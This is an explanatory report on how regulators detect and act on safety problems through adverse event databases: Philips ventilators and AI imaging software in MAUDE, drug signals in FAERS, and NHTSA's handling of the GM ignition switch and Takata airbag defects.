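After the announcement, reports rose sharply. The FDA received more than 116,000 between April 2021 and September 2023, including 561 reports of deaths. Reporting had changed far more than the danger from the machines. Many users had learned what the black dust was, and Philips was also submitting old complaints. In a statement published by Sleep Review, the company said complaints rose steeply after its public announcements. The reports alone cannot establish whether the foam caused any of the deaths.

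The same reliance on the manufacturer weakened the repairs. The FDA initially approved a replacement foam based partly on the company's own tests. During an inspection later in 2021, it learned that a similar device, sold outside the United States with the new foam, had failed a safety test for chemical emissions. The agency then asked Philips to hire an independent laboratory. Inspectors also found that the company had no documented analysis supporting its choice of which foam-containing products to recall. In January 2022, the FDA announced a further recall of ventilators that mistakenly contained the old type of foam.

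### Why MAUDE suits AI devices badly

Software that reads medical scans can get worse without anyone noticing, unlike crumbling foam, which leaves black dust that a patient can see. Suppose a hospital buys a program that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. It catches 95% of bleeds, as the manufacturer promised. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, the images look slightly different, and the program catches only 85%. In a year with 200 bleeds, it misses 30 instead of 10.

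None of those 30 misses looks like a malfunction, because the staff always knew that the program would miss some bleeds, and the radiologist usually finds them an hour later. If a patient dies in the meantime, the bleed is the obvious cause. The hospital doesn't have to report malfunctions, and the manufacturer can't investigate a miss that nobody has complained about. Even if a doctor reports a miss, an engineer can't tell from one scan whether it was among the 10 that would have happened anyway. The fault shows up only as a rise in the miss rate, which can't be calculated from MAUDE because the database doesn't record how often hospitals use a device.

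Ceross and Bergmann found that 215 of the 5.1 million MAUDE reports from the years they studied were about products that consist only of software. They also identified 515 such products among about 2.6 million registered devices, which gives roughly 0.4 reports per software product, against 1.9 per device overall. The comparison is crude because the periods for registrations and reports differ slightly and nobody knows how much hospitals used each product. Software may have been safer, or its failures harder to recognise. The search left out software built into other equipment, such as the program that calculates doses in an insulin pump. The figures predate most of the AI devices now on sale and don't separate AI from other software.

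The FDA has since authorised many more AI devices, and its rules are still changing. *CDRH New*, the FDA device centre's list of announcements, includes an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In September the agency published a notice on exempting several kinds of radiology software from premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. The notice covers programs that detect or diagnose disease in images and programs that prioritise urgent scans, like the one in the example. If these products skip this review, more of their faults will have to be found in use, where MAUDE is least likely to reveal them.

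AI devices have one advantage over breathing machines, since the manufacturer may be able to correct every copy with an update. The manufacturer can also compare the old and new versions on the same scans before releasing it. But the update may behave differently on another hospital's scanner, so someone still has to measure how many bleeds it catches there.

### Searching health records instead

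The hospital could find the fault in its brain scan software by comparing the program's results with the final diagnosis for every scan. It would expect about 10 misses in a year, and 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. This is active surveillance on a small scale, and it includes the total number of scans, the kind of denominator that MAUDE lacks.

In an editorial that accompanied the study by Everhart and colleagues, other researchers say that active surveillance using data from routine health care is essential to device safety. They would keep MAUDE as a supplement, BMJ Group reports. The FDA has begun building an active surveillance system for devices, according to GAO.

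Such a system would need to record which device each patient used and, for AI, which software version. Hospital and insurance records may not contain either. The system would also need a reliable record of what went wrong. The brain scan example works because a later diagnosis shows which scans the program missed. Many harms have no such check, and some take years to appear.

Cancer and respiratory infections are common anyway, so a small increase among users of Philips machines would be hard to detect. Researchers in France and Canada compared cancer among users of different manufacturers' machines and found no higher risk for Philips users. ProPublica notes that the Canadian researchers did not know whether patients used their machines regularly, and that the French team said a longer study with more patients could give firmer results. Particles in a returned machine were much more direct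 evidence that the foam was breaking down, and Philips had that evidence in June 2010.

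## Drug reports: finding a signal and changing the label

The FDA learns about drug reactions much as it learns about device faults, from manufacturers, doctors and patients, but it has more control over what happens next. It can order a company to change a drug's label (the official information on risks and use), and the company must respond by deadlines set in law. By contrast, the FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992.

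### How the database fills up

Drug reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which holds records dating back to 1969. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report voluntarily, either to the FDA or to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, some within 15 days, according to *FDA Drug Topics*, a 2022 presentation by De, an FDA official.

Suppose a man taking a new arthritis drug develops jaundice. His doctor tells the manufacturer, which forwards the report to the FDA, and his wife also reports it through the agency's online form. Unless someone notices that both reports describe the same man, the database will record his liver injury as two cases.

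FAERS contained 32.8 million reports on 11 March 2026, 2.9 million of them involving a death, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). It has received more than 2 million reports a year since 2018, up from 1.2 million in 2014. The arthritis drug Humira has the most, with 662,612, but this count is not adjusted for how many people take the drug. Many reports lack basic facts, such as the patient's age, which is missing from 38.5% of them. De also warns that in some reports the reaction began before the treatment.

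In August 2025 the FDA began releasing FAERS data daily instead of quarterly, as HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025) reported. In March 2026 it launched the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), the single platform that is also due to replace MAUDE. The FDA had been spending about $37 million a year on seven separate databases and expects to save $120 million over five years. AEMS also includes FDA tools that use AI to redact and digitize reports.

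Like the device database, the drug database depends on manufacturers to send their reports. The FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, about three unreported deaths, one of them a suicide, according to PharmTech (2026).

### How many reactions go unreported

The usual estimate of underreporting comes from a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, who put the median at 94%. At that rate, 1,000 reactions would produce about 60 reports. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022), the studies they reviewed compared the number of spontaneous reports with the number of reactions that researchers knew of, suspected or expected from monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices.

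Even very severe reactions can go unreported. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years, or about 27. But at one Australian hospital, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Reporting rates vary so much that nobody can work out the true number of reactions to a particular drug by assuming that 94% go unreported.

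The 2006 figure may also be out of date. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that German reports more than doubled from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with outpatient prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. The most likely reason is a European rule that took full effect in November 2017 and required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions as well.

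Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients a year until 2020, then fell to 2.5 in 2021. The German database has gained many reports of headaches and nausea, but there is no sign that it receives a larger share of the serious cases.

### Comparing one drug with all the others

Because FAERS has no exposure figures, analysts compare drugs within the database, asking whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. This is disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

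PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

- a is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction.
- b is the number that mention the drug with any other reaction.
- c is the number that mention the reaction with any other drug.
- d is the number that mention neither the drug nor the reaction.

Suppose the new arthritis drug has 1,000 reports, and 30 of them mention liver injury. All other drugs together have 200,000 reports, and 1,000 of those mention liver injury.

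| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 3% of the arthritis drug's reports and 0.5% of all other drugs' reports, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6. An analyst would want to look at the 30 liver injury cases.

Now suppose the manufacturer changes the tablet's coating and 5,000 patients complain about the taste. The drug now has 6,000 reports, and the same 30 that mention liver injury make up 0.5% of them. The PRR falls to 1, which is what an analyst would expect from a drug with no liver problem. The drug is as dangerous as before, but the extra reports have hidden the signal. A surge like this is quite possible, since De lists media attention and class action lawsuits among the things that affect reporting.

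Reports about a different drug can hide the signal too. If, instead of the complaints about taste, an older drug became notorious for liver damage and attracted 5,000 reports of it, the comparison group would have 6,000 liver reports out of 205,000, or 2.9%, and the arthritis drug's ratio would again be about 1. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) call this masking in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Analysts can guard against it by comparing the drug only with others for the same kind of illness, or by leaving out the notorious one. They can deal with the complaints about taste by counting only serious reports. But each of these remedies depends on somebody suspecting that the ordinary ratio is misleading.

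### What Bayesian shrinkage adds

The PRR is also unreliable when there are very few reports. Suppose another new drug has only 20 reports, and one of them mentions a nerve disorder that appears in 1 of every 2,000 reports for other drugs. The PRR is (1/20) / (1/2,000) = 100 because of one patient. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of possible reactions will produce many of these flukes.

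Bayesian methods start by assuming that a drug is like the others and move away from that assumption as reports build up. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

For the nerve disorder, the expected number is 20/2,000 = 0.01, so the shrunken ratio is 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, instead of 100. For the arthritis drug, the expected number of liver reports is 5, so the ratio is 30.5/5.5, or about 5.5, slightly below the original 6. Shrinkage therefore removes most of the effect of a single odd report but barely changes a well-supported signal.

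Shrinking the ratio doesn't recover the signal that the complaints about taste had hidden. With 6,000 reports for the arthritis drug, the expected number of liver reports rises to 30, and the shrunken ratio is also 1.

### Why a high ratio does not prove cause

The ratio compares shares of reports, so a drug that causes few other problems can have a high ratio because patients have little else to report. A ratio of 6 therefore doesn't mean that the arthritis drug makes liver injury six times as likely.

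The reported problem may also come from the illness being treated. If doctors give a drug mainly to people with diabetes, its reports will include many cases of kidney disease whether or not the drug harms kidneys. Another medicine that patients take at the same time can also cause the problem.

Hammad and colleagues describe an early alarm about statins, which lower cholesterol. A disproportionate number of reports from statin users mentioned amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The FDA investigated and other researchers ran epidemiological studies, but neither found an increase in risk. Hammad and colleagues work for Takeda, a drug company with an interest in fewer public alarms, but the statin example supports their point.

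Researchers outside the agencies often publish a ratio without investigating further. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up to 56 suspected reactions that other teams had announced from disproportionality, and found no detailed study of any of them. A fairly easy first check is to repeat the analysis in another country's database, as the editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends, since an American lawsuit is unlikely to have the same effect on reports in Japan. Only one of the nine reporting-database studies that the editorial discusses did this.

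### Rofecoxib and ordinary heart attacks

Disproportionality works best for rare, striking reactions and works badly when a drug causes more of something common. The standard example is the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999.

Many people who took it for arthritis were at an age when heart attacks are common. A doctor whose 68-year-old patient had one would probably think of smoking, blood pressure or family history before a painkiller, and so would have no reason to file a report. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, however, is so unusual that doctors look for a drug that might have caused it.

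Clinical trials revealed that rofecoxib endangered the heart. In 2000, a trial found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo and showed that rofecoxib itself raised the risk. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. About 20 of the 46 would probably not have had one without the drug, but no doctor could have identified which 20. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

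### The powers Congress added in 2007

After the trial in 2000, the FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a label that described the heart risk. The FDA could ask for a new label, but it had to negotiate the wording. Congress changed this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007.

Under the Act, once the FDA notifies a company of new safety information that belongs on the label, the company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to order a change, and the company has 15 days to submit it. Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes about three months.

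The FDA can also require a company to study a risk after approval, but only if it decides that reports and active surveillance will not be enough. This power covers cases like rofecoxib, where more reports would have helped little.

The Act also requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risk from its database. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating a possible problem.

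Congress originally went further and required the FDA to screen the database every two weeks and to summarize the reports on each new drug 18 months after approval, or once 10,000 people had used it, if that came later. FDA (2024) concluded that the summaries largely duplicated its existing surveillance and were an inefficient use of its resources. Congress dropped both requirements in 2016. The FDA was assessing its own workload, but a fixed timetable for reading reports does seem less useful than a deadline for acting on them.

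### What happened to 603 signals

Outsiders can use the quarterly lists to follow signals from publication to decision. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* for the 603 potential signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them (68.5%). It acted on 322 of these (78%) and took no action on the other 91. In 319 cases the action included a label change, and in 59 the FDA issued a public communication.

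Most signals reach a decision, but it can take years. The FDA had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old (93.2%), but only 41 of the 204 newer ones (20%). A few signals seem to stay open far longer. The FDA archives a quarterly list once it has dealt with every signal on it, and its current page still includes lists from 2015, 2016 and 2017.

The agency's internal targets are much shorter. Staff have 45 days to decide whether a new signal deserves a full evaluation and then 6 or 12 months to complete one. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), which the FDA commissioned, examined the signals that the agency's drug centre opened between May 2020 and April 2021. Staff usually met both targets, and most signals never went beyond the first stage. But some staff put off opening a case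 to give themselves more time for the preliminary work, so the official figures understate how long that work took. The targets also leave out the time before anyone notices a pattern.

Dhodapkar and colleagues then checked the FDA's decisions against other evidence, using the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The agency had resolved 76 of these, and 57 of the 76 had relevant published research. For 17 of the 57 (29.8%), at least one study corroborated the FDA's action. Relevant assessments from Sentinel, the agency's own active surveillance system, had been published for only four signals, and none of those assessments supported the FDA's action.

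The other label changes may still have been justified. The FDA may have had evidence that it didn't publish, and 70.2% of the publications the researchers found were case reports or case series, which can't settle whether a change was justified. For a rare and distinctive reaction, a few well-documented cases may be enough to justify adding it to the label. According to HCPLive's *Consistent Published Evidence Lacking*, the researchers concluded that the FDA has a "low evidentiary threshold" for adding new reactions to labels.

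A low threshold is defensible when the action takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as adding a sentence to a label. It would be harder to defend for taking a useful drug away from patients.

### Did the new powers bring earlier action?

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs that the FDA approved before and after the 2007 Act took effect. The study followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. For each drug, it recorded the first major safety action, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a safety communication.

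| | Approved before the Act took effect | Approved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with a major safety action within 5 years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to that action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The apparent improvement in the last row covers only drugs that had an action within five years. When the researchers analysed all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, they found no statistically significant change in the time to first action. They estimated that the time fell by 60%, with a margin of error from an 85% fall to a 7% rise. The Act may therefore have shortened the time considerably, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

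The study also left out ordinary label changes, which are the usual result of a signal from FAERS and are what the new deadlines cover. Those deadlines can save only limited time, because much of the delay comes before they apply. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives the dates for telithromycin, an antibiotic that can cause severe liver injury. It went on sale in the United States in April 2004. The FDA issued an advisory 21 months later, in January 2006, and the label changed five months after that. For exenatide, a diabetes drug with reports of pancreatitis, the advisory came after 30 months and the label change three months later.

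### Is a new warning a fix?

Like the leaflet for the heaters, a new label does not change the product. It reduces harm only if doctors read it and then prescribe differently, or monitor patients more closely and catch the reaction early.

The FDA's quarterly lists do not measure this. Once the agency has changed a label or otherwise acted on each signal in a list, it archives the list and stops updating it. In an editorial about the 603 signals, Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller called for "adequate follow-up to ensure safer use", according to HCPLive.

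Researchers who did that follow-up found that some warnings change very little. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain other illnesses or on certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning to say that these patients should not take it, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) examined prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer stopped marketing the drug in the United States in 2000.

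Other warnings have had large effects, some of them unintended. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, and the press covered the warnings heavily. Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, found that antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its expected level in the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 21.7% above the expected level. The fall in prescribing is clear, but the harm is uncertain because critics dispute whether poisonings are a good measure of suicide attempts.

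The cisapride and antidepressant warnings are extreme cases. *Impact of FDA drug risk communications on health care utilization and health behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies and found that some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, while many had a delayed effect or none.

The FDA therefore can't assume that a new label has made patients safer, but checking need not be expensive. Smalley and colleagues used existing records from two health plans and a state Medicaid programme, which showed within a year that the cisapride warning had barely worked.

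## Vehicle defect reports: the General Motors ignition switch and the US regulator

A carmaker can replace a faulty part in cars already on the road, whereas a drug company can't repair a pill that damages the liver and usually changes the label instead. US law requires carmakers to offer a free remedy for a safety defect, and if a manufacturer refuses, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall. Even so, NHTSA received complaints about an ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars for more than ten years before GM recalled them in 2014.

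### Complaints from owners and data from manufacturers

NHTSA learns of most problems from owners, who write, telephone or fill in an online form. It received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined what happened to them in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The form asked owners to choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, and 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong ones. About a quarter of complaints contained too little detail to establish whether there was a safety problem.

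Manufacturers supply the other stream, called early warning data, under the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000. Every quarter they send counts of warranty claims, customer complaints, property damage claims and dealers' reports to NHTSA, sorted by model and component. They also send a record of each claim that a defect killed or injured someone, and field reports in which a technician or employee describes a particular fault.

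The counts are hard to use. A car may have more than 15,000 components, but the regulations provide only 24 codes for them. If an airbag part inside a seat fails, the manufacturer could file the failure under airbags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the code for fires.

NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA staff asked the company about inconsistencies in its reporting in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

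### From a complaint to a recall order

At the time of the 2015 audit, a complaint could lead to a recall through these steps:

1. One employee read every new complaint and passed about 10% of them to eight specialist screeners.
2. A screener who saw a pattern wrote a proposal for an investigation, and division chiefs or a panel accepted or declined it.
3. Investigators carried out a preliminary evaluation, in which they asked the manufacturer for its data. They aimed to finish within 120 days.
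4. If the evidence warranted it, they moved on to an engineering analysis, with inspections and tests. The target for this was a year.
5. If they found a defect that created an unreasonable safety risk, NHTSA urged the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.
6. If the manufacturer refused, NHTSA could issue an initial decision, hold a public meeting and then order a recall.

NHTSA's acting head told Congress that a recall order is "not self-enforcing" (Friedman, 2014, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*). If the manufacturer ignores it, the agency has to prove in court that the defect exists and is unreasonably dangerous. NHTSA spent years trying to get about 50 million airbag inflators recalled because it believed they could explode. In December 2024 it retreated and said it needed to investigate further (Claims Journal, 2024, *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts*). The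 agency still uses the procedure, and in April 2026 it made an initial decision that inflators from the Chinese company DTN are defective (NHTSA, 2026). The recall power also covers automated vehicles, which have their own crash reporting rules.

Most manufacturers issue recalls without an order. According to Friedman, they recalled more than 86 million vehicles over ten years after NHTSA investigations, and another 83 million for safety defects that the agency had not investigated. NHTSA had therefore investigated the defects in about half of the recalled vehicles, whereas the FDA identified the problem in only 4% of device recalls. The comparison is rough because one figure counts vehicles and the other counts recalls, but the gap is large.

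### Eleven years of warnings about one switch

The GM switch turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "run" to "accessory", the position that powers the radio with the engine off. The car then lost its power steering and power brakes, and its front airbags would not deploy in a crash.

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, summarised the findings for the Senate. Federal prosecutors published the company's later admissions in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors And Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. Together with the 2015 audit, these give the following history:

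- 2002: A GM engineer approved the switch, although a prototype had turned more easily than the company's specification allowed.
- 2003: NHTSA received its first complaints. One driver's knee had hit the keys of a Saturn Ion and shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed this under headlight switches.
- 2004–2005: GM engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety problem. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and sent dealers a bulletin with advice for drivers.
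- August 2005: NHTSA began examining a fatal crash in Maryland. The airbags of a Chevrolet Cobalt had not deployed, and its switch was in the accessory position.
- 2006: The engineer who had approved the switch made it harder to turn but kept the old part number. For years, GM's investigators could not understand why older and newer Cobalts had such different crash records.
- February 2007: A Wisconsin state trooper investigating another fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the switch had prevented the airbags from deploying. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June.
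- November 2007: An NHTSA panel declined to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal listed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths.
- 2008: The screener who was monitoring the problem left NHTSA, and nobody took over.
- 2010: NHTSA reconsidered the proposal and again opened no investigation, because the rate of complaints had fallen.
- Spring 2012: GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could disable the airbags. The law gave the company five working days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months.
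- 2013: An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they differed.
- February 2014: GM recalled about 700,000 cars. By March the recall covered more than 2 million, and by June 2015 GM had recalled 8.7 million US vehicles over ignition switches.
- September 2015: GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million.

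By then, the count of victims had reached 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). GM acknowledged 15 deaths. The company also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits, according to Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*. Prosecutors had charged no individual employees. NHTSA could have fined GM no more than $35 million for reporting late, so the serious financial threat came from prosecutors and the courts.

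### Stalls in one file, airbags in another

GM and NHTSA both had evidence of stalling and of airbag failure, and both treated them as separate problems. GM categorised one report about the switch as an engine fault, another as an electrical fault, and its bulletin to dealers as a steering matter. The bulletin also avoided the word "stall", which GM thought would suggest a more serious safety issue, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Reports of airbags failing to open went to NHTSA's airbag staff.

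Those staff believed that airbags stayed ready to fire for up to 60 seconds after a car lost power, and Friedman testified that GM's service literature supported this. If that were true, they could have learned nothing about the airbags from the position of the switch in a wrecked car. But the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that an internal NHTSA review had concluded that investigators wrongly assumed newer airbags worked like older ones.

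The Wisconsin trooper made the connection by searching NHTSA's public website. The site had five complaints about Cobalts switching off while being driven, and three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. Two NHTSA employees read the trooper's report in 2007, and neither noted the connection. The agency's crash investigators had also raised the possibility in a report that they said they sent to the defects office in April 2007. The defects office told the auditors its staff had not reviewed the report.

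NHTSA had reasonable grounds for doubt in 2007. It had examined two fatal Cobalt crashes in detail, and in both, a car carrying people who were not wearing seat belts had left the road and hit trees. Airbags may be designed not to deploy in such crashes, because an airbag can injure someone who is out of position. An NHTSA investigator had also calculated that complaints about airbags not deploying were no more common for the Cobalt and Ion than for similar cars.

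The complaint rate was a poor guide, however, because a driver who dies in a crash can't file a complaint, and a survivor may not know that the airbag should have opened. The manufacturer's data were more worrying. Safety Research & Strategies (2014), a firm that investigates vehicle safety, notes that Cobalt airbags had a significantly higher rate of warranty claims than those of similar cars. NHTSA still did not open an investigation after its 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles, in which the Cobalt ranked 15th for airbag complaints but 2nd for injuries and 4th for deaths.

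GM finally combined the two sets of reports when it was considering a recall. Its slides, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published, list 23 alleged airbag failures and 26 complaints to NHTSA about ignitions switching off in moving cars. NHTSA could have made much the same list years earlier from its own files.

### What the inspector general found in 2015

One employee read all the complaints, about 330 a day, and spent half of each day on other work. Four hours of reading would allow about 44 seconds per complaint. In roughly the year before the recall, this screener forwarded 27 of the 926 complaints about the affected GM cars to specialists, or 3%, compared with the usual 10%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had failed to deploy. The specialists closed them with notes such as "no actionable trend indicated".

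Statistical tests could have helped, but NHTSA had never established what the results would look like if there were no defects. If a test ranks 2,000 combinations of model and component by how quickly warranty claims are rising, one combination will always rank first, even if no car has a defect. To judge whether that top score deserves attention, an analyst has to know how high it would be by chance. The staff who interpreted the scores had no training in statistics. One test gave different answers when they ran it twice on the same data, and managers did not see this as a problem.

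In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. Staff noticed only after the recall. They had read one of the 13 field reports on Cobalt airbags that may have involved the switch.

Three screeners who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags, and NHTSA had hired one of them to review child seats. Managers also disagreed about how much evidence an investigation needed. According to NHTSA's lawyers, the agency could force a recall by showing that a problem was severe and either frequent or traceable to a specific cause. The head of screening wanted all three before proposing even an investigation. Screeners therefore had to look for the cause themselves, and one froze a brake part to see what ice would do to it. In 2013, NHTSA turned down 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and other light vehicles,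 and it recorded no reason for 18 of the 32.

### More staff, but still slow

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It said that crash investigators now attended the meetings where managers chose cases, and that staff would consider how a fault in one system might disable another. It also asked for another $90 million and 380 more employees across the agency, according to Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Promises Recall Process Overhaul*.

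In 2016 NHTSA began assigning the teams in its defects office to particular manufacturers instead of particular vehicle systems. This is probably the most relevant reform, since one team would now see both GM's stalls and its airbag failures.

The office also grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but did not open more investigations. It opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and 5 engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and 4 from 2018 to 2021. The inspector general's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined 35 investigations and found that 33 had missed their time targets.

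| Type of investigation | Target | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Check on an earlier recall | 120 days | 488 | None in sample |

The shorter times for 2021 are weak evidence of improvement. Half of those cases were still open when the auditors counted, and a case that began in 2021 had had less time to run than one from 2018. Staff blamed the delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence and slow replies from manufacturers. They also said managers needed time to word their rejections of public petitions tactfully.

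Some delays came from informal dealings with manufacturers. In one case, NHTSA decided not to open an investigation because it thought a company had agreed to act. Four months later the company had done nothing and could not recall the conversation. NHTSA agreed to document the outcomes of its negotiations, but it rejected the auditors' recommendation for a consistent procedure for conducting them.

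### The case for opening few investigations

NHTSA argues in its defence that most complaints do not indicate a defect and that it has to save its investigators for the serious cases. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints, of which 57% did not need further substantive review. In 2015 it had 16 investigators for 265 million vehicles. If they had opened a case on every plausible proposal, the most dangerous defects would have waited longer. One manager also feared that repeated investigations without a recall would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. The number of investigations also understates NHTSA's influence, because manufacturers often start a recall after discussions with the agency, before it opens a case.

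This is a good reason to set aside complaints about sharp door edges, but a much weaker reason to decline a proposal that listed four deaths. About 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, which suggests NHTSA mostly chose cases it expected to win. In 2007 the agency's head of enforcement, who had missed the panel meeting, called the airbag proposal "one we want to jump on".

NHTSA also had options that took less work than a full investigation. It could have tested a Cobalt to see whether the airbags still worked with the switch in the accessory position. Its lawyers said it could demand information from manufacturers before opening a case, but three of the eight specialist screeners did not know this. After the GM recall, NHTSA said it would send manufacturers early notices about problems that might be very severe but that it did not have enough evidence to investigate.

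Friedman also argued that GM had withheld critical information. GM did conceal the defect from 2012, but that concealment does not explain the 2007 decision. At that time, GM's staff had not yet connected the switch to the airbags, and NHTSA already had the trooper's report.

### A recalled car is not necessarily a repaired one

Owners have to bring in recalled cars for repair, and the parts may not be ready. When GM announced its recall in February 2014, it did not expect replacement switches until April. In the meantime it warned owners to take everything but the key off their key rings, which did not fix the switch.

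Manufacturers must write to owners within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, and then report for 18 months on how many vehicles they have repaired. *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), another audit by the inspector general, found that manufacturers reported repairing 60% to 70% of the vehicles recalled from 2012 to 2016. Those recalls involved 191.3 million vehicles, counting a vehicle once for each year it was recalled, so roughly 57 million to 77 million repairs remained undone. NHTSA had the authority to verify the manufacturers' figures but did not.

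The agency has since adopted a more systematic way of tracking recalls. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), which covers rates up to 2022, describes a statistical model that helps staff identify the factors behind low completion rates.

A completed repair may not solve the problem either. NHTSA's oversight falls short of a closure test because the agency does not generally question a manufacturer's choice of remedy without a reason. It can open an inquiry if problems continue, as it did in 2021 over a Ford recall for pickup tailgates that opened while the trucks were moving.

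The Takata airbag recall shows how long a dangerous part can stay in use. Inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, could burst in a crash and spray metal at the people in the car. Carmakers began recalling them in 2008, and by January 2018 the recalls covered an estimated 37 million US vehicles. Takata had falsified test data since 2000, which hid the defect from its customers. It pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2017 and declared bankruptcy that June.

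NHTSA was slow to act on an August 2013 consumer complaint indicating that the Takata airbag recalls did not cover enough vehicles. In 2015 the agency made Takata hand over test data and took charge of coordinating the repairs. It placed Gulf Coast states and tropical islands in a separate high-humidity region because heat and moisture make the inflators more likely to burst.

By July 2018, ten years after the first recalls, 15 people in the United States had died. By January 2023, NHTSA had confirmed 24 deaths and more than 400 injuries.

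## Aviation reports: when they lead to fixes, and the warnings missed at Washington

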